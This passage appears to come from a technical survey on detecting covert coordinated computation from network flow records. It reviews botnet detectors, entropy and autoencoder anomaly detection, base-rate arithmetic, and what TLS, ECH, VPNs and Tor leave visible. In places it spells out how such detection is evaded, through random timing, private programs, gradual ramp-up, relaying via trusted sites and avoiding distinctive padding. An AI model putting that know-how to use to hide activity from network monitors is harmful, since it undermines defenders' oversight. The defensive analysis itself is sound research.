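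The six pairs among A, B, C and D all score 0.87 or 0.93, and the four pairs that include E score between 0.14 and 0.16. If the observer calls a pair alike when it scores above 0.8, six of the ten pairs are alike. This is more than half, so the group counts as uniform under BotSniffer's rule for pairs. With the probabilities used above, four such days in a row bring the group's score to 5.55, and the observer raises an alarm.

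The calculation would be the same if A, B, C and D were four thermostats of the same brand and E were a person reading the manufacturer's website. The error comes from θ₀, which BotSniffer sets low because people rarely type similar messages at the same moment. Thermostats resemble each other nearly every day, so for them θ₀ is also about 0.8. Each day they look alike should then add ln(0.8/0.8) = 0, and no number of days would justify an alarm. The test also treats the days as independent evidence, although four devices running the same software will look alike every day. BotSniffer's limits on error hold only if θ₀ describes the innocent groups actually on the network.

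### BotMiner: similar communication and similar misconduct

BotMiner, which Gu, Zhang and Lee developed with Roberto Perdisci in the same year, drops the requirement that the machines share a server. It combines each machine's connections to one destination and port over a day into a "conversation". It describes each conversation by the distribution of four quantities: connections per hour, packets per connection, bytes per packet and bytes per second. It sorts the values of each quantity into 13 ranges, which gives 52 numbers per conversation. A clustering program groups conversations whose numbers are close.

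BotMiner groups machines that communicate alike and, separately, machines that engage in the same kind of suspicious activity, such as scanning the same port or downloading the same program. It then scores each machine by how far its activity groups overlap with its communication groups. If four machines scan, five communicate alike and three do both, the overlap is three of the six machines, or 0.5. In the published tests, BotMiner treated a machine as suspicious if its score showed any overlap or if it belonged to two different kinds of activity group.

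Gu and colleagues ran BotMiner on ten days of traffic from a computing department at Georgia Tech. They added recordings of eight botnets, one at a time, to the second day's traffic. BotMiner detected all eight and found between 75% (three machines out of four) and 100% of the machines in each. On the original traffic, it wrongly flagged between 0% and 1% of the active machines each day. Many of these had downloaded programs from websites that were not on its list of trusted sites.

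For the three largest botnets, which contained 354 of the 374 infected machines, the researchers assumed the harmful activity or inferred it from separate observations. These results therefore mainly test the communication half, where they support premise 2. BotMiner put 258 of the 259 machines in one real chat botnet into a single group. For each of two peer-to-peer botnets, Storm with 13 machines and Nugache with 82, it put every machine into a single group.

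The communication half of BotMiner can't distinguish a botnet from other traffic on its own. On the second day, before the researchers added any botnet, the department's 638 active machines produced about 131,000 conversations, which BotMiner sorted into 2,897 groups, all presumably innocent. The activity half narrowed these to one suspicious group of two machines.

### Learning from captured programs

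*BotFinder* (Tegeler, Fu and colleagues, 2012) pointed out two weaknesses of BotSniffer and BotMiner. Both rely on noisy activity such as spam, but by then many botnets were quietly stealing passwords and card numbers instead. Both also need at least two infected machines on the same network, because they compare machines with one another. BotFinder compares each machine's traffic with recorded traffic from known malicious programs, so it can detect a single infected machine.

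The researchers ran an average of 32 samples from each of six malware families for a day or two. For each series of connections between two addresses, they calculated five features:

- the average time between connections
- the average duration of a connection
- the average number of bytes sent
- the average number of bytes received
- the strongest repeating frequency, which a Fourier transform extracts from the starting times

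BotFinder's model of a malware family lists the typical values of each of five traffic features. The model for Dedler, a spam program, includes intervals of 850 or 2,100 seconds and requests of 140 bytes. BotFinder raises an alarm if a machine's traffic matches at least three of the five features closely enough. It does not read payloads, so ordinary flow records are sufficient.

In tests that mixed malware recordings with traffic from a laboratory of about 80 machines, BotFinder detected 77% of the samples with a false-positive rate of five in a million. The detection rate ranged from 49% for Bifrose, whose traffic was irregular, to 100% for Banbra. The false-positive rate appears to count series of connections rather than machines, which makes false alarms seem rarer than an administrator would find them. In a day-by-day check of the same laboratory, BotFinder raised 14 false alarms in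 twelve weeks.

BotFinder also processed 37 days of flow records from a large internet provider, covering 25 billion connections and about a million machines. It raised 542 alarms, around 15 a day. Public blacklists contained 302 of the suspicious outside addresses, or 56%. Another 46 belonged to Apple and were almost certainly false alarms. Nobody knew which of the provider's customers were infected, so the test gives no detection rate.

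BotFinder also handles random timing better. It still detected more than 60% of the samples when the researchers varied the intervals by up to 100% of their average, as much as in the botnet that escaped BotSniffer's timing test, because sizes and durations continued to match. But collecting enough data can take a long time. At the researchers' minimum of 50 connections, a machine that connects every ten minutes provides enough in about eight hours, while one that connects once a day takes seven weeks.

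Dietrich, Rossow and Pohlmann, in *CoCoSpot* (2012), used a finer kind of similarity. Many malicious programs open a conversation with a fixed exchange, and the lengths of the messages betray it even when their content is encrypted. Two conversations of the Palevo botnet, for example, began with messages of these lengths in bytes:

- 21, 21, 30, 197, 32, 10, 23, 10
- 21, 21, 30, 283, 21, 10, 23, 10

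CoCoSpot takes the difference between the two lengths at each position, divides it by the larger length, and averages the results over up to eight messages. The average is 8% for this pair, and 48% for the first Palevo conversation and one from a different botnet, Virut. The full method also compares the protocols and, for web traffic, the variety of characters in the requests. It groups known conversations by these distances, calculates an average member for each group, and gives more weight to positions where the lengths hardly vary. It then assigns a new conversation to the nearest group, or to none if all are too far away.

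CoCoSpot recognised more than 88% of about 87,000 command-and-control conversations, with a false-positive rate below 0.1%. Dietrich and colleagues had first excluded several malware families, including SpyEye and Carberp, because their message lengths were not distinctive enough. The harmless conversations in the test came from malware running in a laboratory, which also contacts ordinary websites, so the false-positive rate for a household or an office could be quite different. An observer cannot apply the method to standard flow records, because these contain only totals for each connection rather than the length of each message.

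### When the operator imitates a popular website

The 2008 and 2012 methods dealt with programs whose traffic followed fixed patterns. Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing tool that criminals also use, lets its operator edit a configuration file to set how often an infected machine checks in, how much the interval varies and which website the traffic imitates. Operators most often imitate Amazon and jQuery, a widely used library of web code.

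*Striking Back At Cobalt* (Parssegny, Mazel and colleagues, 2025), a study involving the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, tested whether flow metadata still reveals such traffic. The researchers recorded Cobalt Strike traffic using four configurations, mixed the recordings with ordinary traffic and trained a classifier on packet counts, sizes and similar fields. They measured success by the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged connections that are malicious) with recall (the share of malicious connections that are flagged). A perfect score is 1.

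Average scores in the laboratory ranged from 0.78 to 1. Traffic that imitates a website's headers does not reproduce the site's balance of sent and received data. Routine check-ins have a small, fixed size, and an infected machine delivering stolen data sends more than it receives, unlike a shopper. The classifier did better when the flow records separated the two directions and included the smallest and largest packet sizes. This raised the score for distinguishing encrypted traffic disguised as Amazon from general web traffic from 0.84 to 0.92.

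The results were weaker on recordings of real attacks. The classifier scored 0.99 on an attack whose jQuery disguise it had seen in training, but it scored lower on four encrypted attacks with unfamiliar disguises. Scores on those four rose to between 0.92 and 0.98 only after new models were trained on them, using the more detailed records. Metadata can therefore expose a disguise that defenders have already recorded, but it seems less likely to expose a new one.

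Parssegny and colleagues also found that their classifier at first relied heavily on artifacts of the laboratory setup, which affected connection times and two technical flags in the packets. The times differed because the malicious server was on the same virtual network as its victim, and the flags differed because the malicious traffic came from Windows and the ordinary traffic from Linux. The team removed these fields. Similar artifacts could have inflated earlier results, and the team notes that few earlier studies state how many malicious configurations they tested.

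### Asking the server directly

Unlike the methods above, which detect suspicious traffic as it passes, *BotScan* (Alam, Jain and colleagues, 2026) searches the internet for command servers, without access to anyone's traffic. It runs captured malware from household devices such as cameras and routers, records the first messages the malware sends to its server, and sends the same messages to other addresses. A server that gives the expected reply is probably controlling a botnet.

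At least 72% of 1,842 recent samples used messages that the researchers could replay, sometimes after changing a detail such as the sender's address. BotScan was tested on 528 known command servers and 800 harmless ones. It found 74.8% of the command servers with a precision of 98.8%, which implies about five false alarms among the harmless servers. In two searches of the internet, BotScan found 896 active command servers, 112 of which were missing from three widely used threat lists. The typical server answered only one probe in ten, so a server that ignores a single probe may still be a command server.

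BotScan finds command servers, not the machines they control, but its results can help explain why several machines contact the same address. An internet provider that knows an address belongs to a command server has reason to suspect a customer after a single flow record to that address, without looking for a group of machines that behave alike or for regular timing.

### Innocent coordination

The main objection to premise 2 is that ordinary devices are coordinated too. Computers request the time from a time server at regular intervals, in messages of fixed size. When a company releases a software update, thousands of machines download the same file from the same servers within hours. Smart televisions send reports to their manufacturer in a common format. Between them, these examples show all four marks. In a sense, the marks correctly indicate common control even here, since a manufacturer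 that can update a million televisions does control them.

None of these studies measured time servers or televisions separately, but their false alarms are consistent with the objection. BotSniffer's timing test flagged email and bus timetables, BotMiner flagged people who had downloaded the same program, and BotFinder flagged Apple.

Defenders usually filter out innocent coordination by listing known addresses as trusted destinations. Listing time servers, Apple and the large update services leaves a manageable number of alarms. Removing Apple alone raised the blacklisted share of BotFinder's suspicious addresses from 56% to 61%. The list works well for popular services but less well for the many small ones. It also lets a botnet operator hide instructions by passing them through a trusted website. The BotMiner paper acknowledges that this would evade its system for as long as the list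 is in use.

They also require evidence beyond coordination, either harmful activity or a match with a known malicious program. Most of the low false-alarm rates depend on this extra evidence.

### What a quiet computation would escape

A hidden computation might not attack anyone or use a program that researchers have captured. The table shows what each method requires. The false-alarm figures are not directly comparable, because some are based on servers and others on machines or connections.

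| Method | Published detection | Published false alarms | Needs visible harmful activity? | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BotSniffer, timing test | 5 of 6 botnets | 0.7% of web servers | No | Steady intervals |
| BotSniffer, group test | 8 of 8 botnets | None | Yes, except for chat | Readable messages for chat |
| BotMiner | 75–100% of machines in each botnet | 0–1% of machines per day | Yes | At least two infected machines |
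| BotFinder | 77% of samples | 5 in a million series of connections | No | Captured program |
| CoCoSpot | Over 88% of conversations | Under 0.1% of conversations | No | Captured program, message lengths |
| Cobalt Strike study | F1 of 0.78 to 1 in the laboratory | Included in F1 | No | Recordings of the same disguise |
| BotScan | 74.8% of servers | About 0.6% of servers | No | Captured program, replayable messages |

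Suppose two hundred machines run a private program and fetch work from a rented server every few hours, with random delays. BotMiner would group their conversations but find no malicious activity to link to them. BotSniffer's group test would miss them for the same reason, and the random delays would defeat its timing test. Methods that learn from samples would have no samples of the private program to train on. An observer could still notice that two hundred machines contact one obscure server in similar ways, which would justify a closer look at the server.

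Detection would be considerably easier if investigators had even one copy of the program. They could run it, record the timing, sizes and opening messages of its traffic, and search flow records for other machines that behave the same way. They might get a copy from a seized computer or from a participant who reports the project.

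## Anomaly detection on flow records and its false alarms

Investigators who have no copy of a hidden program, and so no known pattern to look for, can still search flow records for departures from normal traffic. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) describes this method, anomaly detection, as treating everything unusual for a computer or user as suspect. It could reveal a program nobody has seen before, but innocent traffic is often unusual too. Premise 5, that the observer can find the pattern without flagging too many innocent machines, is therefore hardest to satisfy with this method.

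### Entropy of addresses and ports

Some events barely change the volume of traffic but do change how it is distributed over addresses and ports. Lakhina, Crovella and Diot (2005), in *Mining Anomalies Using Traffic Feature Distributions*, measured this with entropy. Suppose an observer counts S packets in a five-minute window, and nᵢ of them go to destination address i. The entropy of the destination addresses is

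H = −Σ (nᵢ/S) × log₂(nᵢ/S)

H is 0 if every packet goes to the same address. It reaches its maximum, log₂ N, if N addresses receive equal numbers of packets. The same formula works for source addresses and for ports.

In the invented example below, the ordinary window contains eight packets. The next window contains the same eight plus a port scan, in which one machine looks for a weakness by sending a packet to each of eight more ports at a single address.

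| | Ordinary window | Entropy | Window with scan | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packets per destination address | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 10, 2, 2, 2 | 1.55 |
| Packets per destination port | 4, 2, 1, 1 | 1.75 | 4, 2, 1, 1, and 1 for each of eight more ports | 3.38 |

For the addresses in the ordinary window, each share is 1/4 and log₂(1/4) is −2, so H = 4 × 1/4 × 2 = 2. The scan concentrates the addresses and disperses the ports, so address entropy falls and port entropy rises. On a busy link, a scan adds too few packets to stand out by volume, but these two changes in entropy can still show.

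Lakhina and colleagues applied the idea to Abilene, a network that connected over 200 American universities. Its 11 sites formed 121 routes, one for each pair of entry and exit points. For every route and every five minutes, they calculated four entropies from sampled flow records, which gave 484 numbers per window. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the main ways in which many measurements vary together. Ten such patterns accounted for about 85% of the variation. They subtracted whatever these patterns explained and flagged a window if the remainder was unusually large.

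In three weeks of traffic, volume measures and entropy together produced 444 alarms, 258 of them from entropy alone. The researchers inspected all 444 by hand and found that 221 were very large transfers between two machines, mostly routine speed tests by the physics laboratory SLAC. Another 85 were scans or attempts to flood a target with traffic, and the volume measures detected none of the 58 scans. The researchers could not explain 64 alarms and classed 43 as clearly false.

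Lakhina and colleagues put the false-alarm rate at about 10% of detections. That figure is fair for a network operator, who wants to know about a huge transfer even if it is harmless. But the method detects unusual traffic, and only 19% of the alarms involved hostile activity, so an investigator interested only in that would count the rest as false alarms.

When the researchers mixed recorded scans by a computer worm into the Abilene traffic, they used entropy to detect about 80% of them, even when the scans made up only 0.63% of a route's packets. The three hundred households imagined earlier, each sending 40 packets to one server every ten minutes, would together send 20 packets per second. That is about 1% of the traffic on an average Abilene route, so the method might have flagged them if they all used the same route and started at once. Their traffic would have concentrated destination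 addresses and dispersed source addresses, as does traffic from a crowd of visitors to a popular website.

Gao, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Hunting in the Dark*, tested entropy on a real hidden computation. Crackonosh is malware that mines the cryptocurrency Monero on other people's gaming computers. Each infected machine looks for others by sending about ten packets per second to random addresses, on a port that changes every midnight. The researchers watched blocks of unused addresses, where all arriving traffic is unsolicited. Crackonosh adds a random number of bytes to each packet, which makes them harder to block by size. But other scanning programs send packets of a few fixed sizes, so the padding gave Crackonosh an unusually high packet-size entropy of almost 7 bits.

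Between 2022 and early 2025, the number of infected addresses seen per day fell from about 90,000 to 26,000 as owners cleaned their machines. By the end, Crackonosh's port often ranked below twentieth by number of senders, but packet-size entropy still identified it consistently. Gao and colleagues point out that the malware's developers could have defeated this measure by leaving out the padding. A computation whose machines contacted only one another would be even harder to find, because it would send nothing to unused addresses.

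### A learned model of normal traffic

An observer can train a model on ordinary traffic and measure how badly new traffic fits it, instead of choosing a statistic such as entropy. A common choice is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each flow record into a few numbers and then reconstructs the record from them.

1. The observer trains the network on ordinary records until its reconstructions are close to the originals.
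2. The observer runs it on other ordinary records and notes the reconstruction errors. To allow 1% false alarms, the threshold is the error that only 1% of these records exceed.
3. The system flags any new record whose error exceeds the threshold.

Suppose each record has two measurements, each scaled to a mean of 0. In ordinary traffic they rise and fall together, so the network can compress them into their average and reconstruct both from it. It turns the record (1.0, 1.2) into (1.1, 1.1), with a mean squared error of 0.01. The record (3.0, 3.2) also has an error of 0.01, although its values are much larger. But (1.0, −1.0) becomes (0, 0), with an error of 1. The score is high for combinations that ordinary traffic lacks, such as many packets with very few bytes.

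In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Zaro (2026) tested an autoencoder on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used collection of recorded attacks and harmless traffic. The autoencoder compressed 82 measurements per flow into 16 numbers and was trained on 80,000 harmless flows. With the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it detected an average of 4.6% of the flows across six types of attack. It detected 18% of port scan flows but no password-guessing or web attacks. The test set contained only 221 botnet flows, of which it detected 4.5%.

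The same autoencoder did well on another common measure, with an average AUROC of 0.90. This means that a randomly chosen attack flow had a larger error than a randomly chosen harmless flow about 90% of the time. The two results are compatible because harmless traffic contains many odd flows. Most attacks had a larger error than a typical harmless flow, but few had a larger error than 99% of harmless flows.

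Entropy and autoencoder methods also depend on when the observer learns what is normal. A computation already running at that time would be part of the baseline. An operator could add machines slowly, so that no single window changed much. Anomaly detection is therefore better suited to finding a computation that starts suddenly than one that runs steadily for months.

### The base-rate problem

Even an excellent detector can produce mostly false alarms if the activity is rare. Suppose internet providers monitor 100 million subscriber lines, and 10,000 of them take part in a hidden computation, a base rate of 0.01%. A detector that finds 99% of the participants and wrongly flags 0.1% of the other lines would flag 9,900 participants and about 100,000 other lines.

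- Participants flagged: 10,000 × 0.99 = 9,900
- Innocent lines flagged: 99,990,000 × 0.001 = 99,990
- Precision: 9,900 / (9,900 + 99,990) = 9%

Ten of every eleven flagged lines are innocent. In general, if b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate,

precision = b × d / (b × d + (1 − b) × f)

Better detection would hardly help, since a detector that found all 10,000 participants would still have a precision of only 9.1%. A lower false-positive rate makes a much larger difference:

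| False-positive rate | Innocent lines flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 999,900 | 1% |
| 0.1% | 99,990 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 50% |
| 0.001% | 1,000 | 91% |

For half its flags to be correct, the detector can wrongly flag only about one innocent line in 10,000, the same as the base rate.

Axelsson made this argument for a small office whose computers log a million events a day. He assumed two intrusions a day with ten events each, a base rate of 2 intrusion events in 100,000. If a detector catches all of them and also flags one harmless event in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are genuine. If it flags one harmless event in 1,000, only about 2% are genuine, and Axelsson expected that people would stop responding to its alarms.

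As with BotFinder, it matters whether a false-positive rate is measured per connection or per household. Suppose each household produces 10,000 flow records a day, and a detector wrongly flags one record in 100,000. If the errors are independent, it flags nearly 10% of innocent households every day.

An observer could act only on lines that the detector flags two weeks in a row. If errors in different weeks were independent, the false-positive rate would fall to 0.1% × 0.1%, or one in a million. About 100 innocent lines and 9,801 participants would remain, for a precision of 99%.

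But many errors repeat. Suppose half of the false alarms come from households with an unusual device that looks suspicious every week. About 50,000 innocent lines then remain after two weeks, precision is only 16%, and waiting longer does not improve it. Requiring alarms to repeat removes accidental errors, such as a one-off download, but not errors with a permanent cause. Waiting before reacting to a signal can still make sense. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring them makes the detector useless, and proposes policies based on waiting times.

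An observer could also group the flagged lines by the server they contact, as some botnet detectors do. Suppose all 9,900 flagged participants use one server, while the devices on the 99,990 innocent lines come from 500 manufacturers, each with its own server. The observer then has 501 groups to examine instead of about 110,000 lines. All but one of these groups are false alarms, but the list is short enough to work through. Grouping does not help if the participants have no server in common.

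### Why laboratory scores mislead

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why network operators rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, although the same techniques worked well for recommending products or recognising text. They argued that machine learning is better at finding things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. Errors are also more serious in this setting, because an analyst has to investigate each false alarm, whereas a poor book recommendation does almost no harm. Traffic varies enormously even within one network. An alarm indicates only that something is unusual, so the analyst still has to work out what it means.

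Zaro's results support the point about novelty. Four models trained on labelled attacks detected over 99.9% of new flows from the attack types they had trained on, at the same 1% false-positive rate. When the training data excluded only the attack type being tested, average detection fell to between 23% and 76%, depending on the model. All four still beat the autoencoder.

Sommer and Paxson also criticised how researchers evaluated these systems. Real traffic is private and hard to label, so most studies use public collections from small test networks, and these contain many errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports duplicated packets, wrongly assembled flows, inconsistent timestamps and faulty labels in data from the institute that produced CIC-IDS2017. *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) cites an analysis that found recurring design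 flaws, including unclear labels and limited variety, across seven popular collections.

Some errors make detection look easier than it is. Zaro started from a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 and still removed 384,774 of its 2.1 million flows, nearly all of them exact duplicates. If a researcher leaves duplicates in and splits the data randomly, the test set will include records the model was trained on. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) notes reports of overlap between training and test data in UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT. In HIKARI2021, some fields appear to act as record identifiers, according to *Binary and Multiclass Cyberattack Classification on GeNIS Dataset* (2025), so a model can learn those fields without learning anything about attacks.

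Removing duplicates does not make a random split realistic, because almost identical flows from one attack can still end up in both the training and test sets. Zaro therefore repeated the test for three of the models, training on the earliest 70% of the flows and testing on the latest 30%. Detection of known attacks fell only slightly, to between 96% and 99.8%, but the false-positive rate rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 1.6%. On 100 million lines, this increase would add at least 400,000 false alarms, even though both parts of the data came from the same five days of recording. Traffic changes much more over months and years, and *Drift-Based Dataset Stability Benchmark* (2025) warns that recordings quickly become obsolete. Models trained on CIC-IDS2017 often do poorly on data from another network.

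The mix of traffic in a test can also make a detector look better than it would in practice. Rupanetti and Kaabouch (2025), in *Leveraging Machine Learning for Botnet Attack Detection in Edge-Computing Assisted IoT Networks*, used a sample of 400,000 connections from household devices, half of them malicious. Their random forest, a model in which many decision trees vote, had a reported accuracy of 99.0% but wrongly flagged 4.1% of the harmless connections. On a half-malicious sample, that error rate would imply an accuracy closer to 98%. The same rate on 100 million harmless flow records would produce about 4.1 million false alarms. Port numbers were the most informative fields, but the sender's port is usually temporary, so the models may have partly learned patterns specific to these recordings.

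### A closer look at CTU-13

In *Botnet Detection on CTU-13 Using Lightweight Machine Learning Models*, Gurappa, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) tested three simple models on CTU-13, a set of 13 recordings from the Czech Technical University that combine botnet traffic with other traffic on the university's network. Botnets account for 2.48% of the 10.6 million flows, and the researchers kept this proportion instead of using the artificial half-and-half mix. They trained the models on 70% of the flows, using measurements such as bytes, packets, duration and ports, and tested them on the rest.

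The best model, a random forest, had an AUROC of 0.97. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, it found 60% of the botnet flows with a precision of 50%. These figures imply a false-positive rate of about 1.5%. Flagging flows at random would give a precision of 2.5%, so the model's precision was 20 times better than chance. This is good evidence that flow records are useful even without payloads.

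But the 50% precision depends on a base rate of one flow in 40. If the same rates applied to the 100 million lines, where one in 10,000 takes part, the detector would flag about 6,000 participants and 1.5 million innocent lines, a precision of 0.4%. The study also counted flows rather than machines, so it doesn't show how many infected or innocent computers the model would have flagged. A computer with hundreds of botnet flows might be easy to identify even if the model missed 40% of those flows.

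The test was also easier than real use in two ways. Gurappa and colleagues divided the flows at random, so the model could be trained and tested on different flows from the same infected machine. They also chose the threshold on the test data, although they advise operators to use separate data for this. They recommend testing on other collections, which would show whether the model detects botnets in general or mainly the ones in these recordings.

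### Flags as a reason for a second check

Anomaly detection may still be useful if investigators treat a flag as a reason to run a simple second check rather than as proof. If that check confirmed 95% of the real participants and 1% of the innocent lines, the 9,900 participants and 99,990 innocent lines flagged above would fall to 9,405 and about 1,000, raising precision from 9% to 90%.

The calculation assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first. Another traffic statistic might well flag the same strange thermostat. Looking up who runs the server, or probing it as BotScan does, provides new information.

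The check also has to be quick enough for the number of flags. Gao and colleagues assume that an analyst can check about 12 alerts per hour, or roughly 100 in a working day. At that pace, one analyst would need about 1,100 working days, or more than four years, to check 110,000 lines one by one, but only about five days to check the 501 groups. Low precision is tolerable if the list is short and a mistaken check does little harm, but it would be much harder to defend if a flag led directly to disconnection or a police search.

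The discovery of Crackonosh followed this pattern. Gao and colleagues first noticed a busy port that changed every day and had no known use. By ranking ports with simple measures, they found the daily ports in the larger block of unused addresses within three hours, then used those ports to find the addresses of machines that might be infected. A security team at one of the sites examined individual machines and found that they were mining Monero. The researchers identified the malware only afterwards, from an antivirus company's description. Officials in China's Zhejiang province also checked flagged addresses in the field when they searched for cryptocurrency miners.

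The site's security team could settle the question because it had access to the machines. An internet provider normally cannot access its customers' computers, so it would have to investigate the server they contact or ask the customers.

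## What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

To investigate the server that a group of machines contacts, an observer must first be able to see which server it is. Premise 3 is that this and the rest of the coordination signature survive encryption and decentralised design. Whether they survive encryption depends on what the encryption hides, and "hidden" can mean three things:

- An observer cannot read what the parties send each other.
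- An observer cannot tell who is communicating with whom.
- An observer cannot tell that any communication is taking place.

Encrypting only the content of traffic leaves visible its timing, its volume and which machines are communicating. Tools that conceal the parties also hide who is communicating with whom, at least from some points in the network. Removing the whole signature would require hiding the fact that any communication is taking place.

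### Which fields survive

TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, starts with a handshake in which two computers agree on keys. The browser's first message, the ClientHello, lists the encryption methods the browser supports and usually names the website it wants. After the server's first reply, TLS 1.3, the current version, encrypts the rest of the handshake as well as the data, as *ProtoTab* (2026) summarises. This encryption doesn't affect flow records, because routers compile them from packet headers and their own clocks.

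QUIC, a newer protocol, uses the same encryption and also encrypts details that TCP leaves readable, such as each packet's position in the sequence. A router can't detect when a QUIC connection closes, so it completes the record only after a timeout.

Before connecting to a website, a computer looks up the site's IP address by sending the site's name to a DNS server. Encrypted DNS hides the name, but the flow record of the connection that follows still shows the address. Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) hides the site's name in the TLS handshake.

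A virtual private network (VPN) sends all of a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to an intermediary, which forwards it. Tor, an anonymity network run by volunteers, uses three intermediaries in a row. Each has the addresses of only its immediate neighbours, so none has both the user's address and the destination's.

The table shows what a home internet provider would still see of the invented connection from a household to a rented server.

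| Technology | What it conceals from the provider | What the flow record still contains |
|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | Content | All nine fields |
| QUIC | Content and most transport details | All nine fields, with protocol 17 (UDP) instead of 6 |
| Encrypted DNS | The name the computer looks up | All nine fields of the connection that follows |
| ECH | The website's name in the handshake | All nine fields, though many websites may share the address |
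| VPN | The server's address and port | The household's and the VPN's addresses and ports, with times and totals for the whole tunnel |
| Tor | The server's address and port | The household's and the first relay's addresses and ports, with times and totals for everything sent through that relay |

Encryption alone cannot hide the destination address, because routers need it to deliver the packet. Hiding the destination requires an intermediary, whose own address then appears in the record. None of the six technologies hides the fact that an exchange took place. Most Tor relays are publicly listed, so the provider can usually tell that a customer is using Tor.

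### Encrypted Client Hello in practice

*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) defines the ECH standard, which the internet's main standards body published in March 2026. The browser encrypts the real ClientHello and places it inside an outer one that carries a harmless name, typically one shared by all of a hosting company's customers. An observer learns that the browser is contacting one of those customers but not which one. The browser gets the encryption key through DNS, so an unencrypted lookup would reveal the real name.

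Adoption of Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) depends almost entirely on Cloudflare. For *The Fragile Privacy of Encrypted Client Hello*, Hajda, Oezdil and colleagues checked 13.4 million domains and found that 1.1 million, or 8.2%, supported ECH in February 2025. Cloudflare served 99.99% of those. In Firefox data from April to September 2025, about 180 million handshakes a day used genuine ECH and over 60 billion carried dummy ECH data. Browsers insert the dummy data so that a network cannot block ECH without also blocking ordinary traffic. Russia gets around this by blocking handshakes that carry Cloudflare's shared name.

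Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) does not always hide a site's name. Hajda and colleagues loaded 150,778 websites that advertised ECH, using a browser extension that checked every request. The first connection hid the site's name in 97.3% of cases, but for 8.9% of the sites some request to the same domain revealed it, often because the request went to a subdomain without ECH.

ECH has a limited effect on finding a hidden computation. Standard flow records don't contain website names, so an operator loses the names only if its equipment had been adding them. ECH conceals the destination only when many unrelated services share one IP address, so a rented server with its own address can still be identified by it.

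### Sizes, timing and handshakes

Encryption changes the content of a message but barely changes its length. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, give the relation for modern TLS as

size of encrypted message = size of original message + C

where C is a small constant. If a server sends pieces of 5, 1 and 10 bytes, the encrypted pieces differ in length by exactly as much as the originals. This is how CoCoSpot could recognise botnets by the lengths of their opening messages.

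McDonald and Bar Or of Microsoft applied the idea to chatbots. Many chatbots send their answer piece by piece as the model generates it, so the sizes and timing of the encrypted pieces depend on the text. The researchers had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 models. They also sent 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations from sizes and timing alone, and tested them on versions of the question not used in training.

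The measure of success was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 100% for a classifier that ranks every target conversation above all other conversations. The best classifier scored at least 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Sizes were more informative than timing for most models. The lowest scores, between 71% and 84%, were for models from Amazon and Google and one small Microsoft model. Google's models sent many tokens at once, which obscures the lengths of individual words.

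McDonald and Bar Or also projected results for a case in which only one conversation in about 10,000 concerned the target topic. For the same 17 models, they estimated that an observer could find 5% to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. They advise caution about this projection, which rests on a small sample. For four models, projected precision falls to 10.5% when the observer tries to find half of the targets. A single false alarm among about 2,340 harmless test conversations would produce that figure. If a sample of that size contains no false alarms, the true rate could still be one in 800, which would put precision below 2% even for the 17 models. The experiment demonstrates the leak but doesn't establish that an observer could search a whole country's traffic this way.

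Defences reduced the leak but did not eliminate it. Adding random text to each piece lowered one model's score from 97.5% to 92.9%. Injecting fake packets lowered another's from 98.1% to 93.3% and typically doubled or tripled the traffic. OpenAI, Mistral, xAI and Microsoft introduced fixes between August and October 2025, after the study's data was collected.

Websites and apps also have recognisable traffic. *When Simple Model Just Works* (Jerabek, Luxemburk and colleagues, 2025) uses one of the simplest classifiers available. It describes each connection by the sizes, directions and spacing of its first few packets, finds the most similar connection in its training data and copies that connection's label. Suppose a new connection begins with packets of 500, 1,400 and 200 bytes. A known connection with packets of 510, 1,400 and 180 bytes differs by 10 + 0 + 20 = 30 bytes, and one with packets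 of 300, 1,400 and 900 bytes differs by 900, so the new connection gets the first one's label. The real method also adds weighted differences in direction and spacing to this total.

One method identified which of 191 web services a TLS connection belonged to with 92.3% accuracy, using the connection's first seven packets and a vote among very similar connections. It was trained on one week of traffic from national backbone links and tested on later weeks. For 102 services that used QUIC, it needed 17 packets and reached 72.9%. More complex published methods had reached 97.2% for TLS and 80.9% for QUIC.

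Removing the website's name from the handshake does not prevent this kind of classification. *When Handshakes Go Dark* (2026) reports that LEXNet, an existing classifier, still achieved 76% to 87% accuracy on collections of TLS 1.3 and QUIC traffic. Its accuracy was almost the same for three different encryption methods, which is expected if LEXNet relies on the sizes and order of packets rather than on the encrypted bytes.

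The handshake can identify the program as well as the website. Programs built on different software list their encryption methods and options differently in the ClientHello, the handshake's first message. Firefox, for example, has placed the website's name earlier in the message than Chromium, the software behind Chrome. An observer can read the ClientHello, or the outer one when Encrypted Client Hello (ECH) is used. An investigator with a copy of a hidden program could record its ClientHello and look for the same one elsewhere, but programs that use the same software library may all send identical messages.

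All these methods need the sizes of individual packets or the contents of the handshake. An operator that keeps only the nine standard fields couldn't use them and would have to rely on traffic totals and on which addresses contacted each other.

### Classifiers that learned the wrong thing

Some researchers have reported accuracies of up to 98% for models that they believed could find patterns in the encrypted bytes themselves. Two 2025 critiques traced most of that success to flawed tests.

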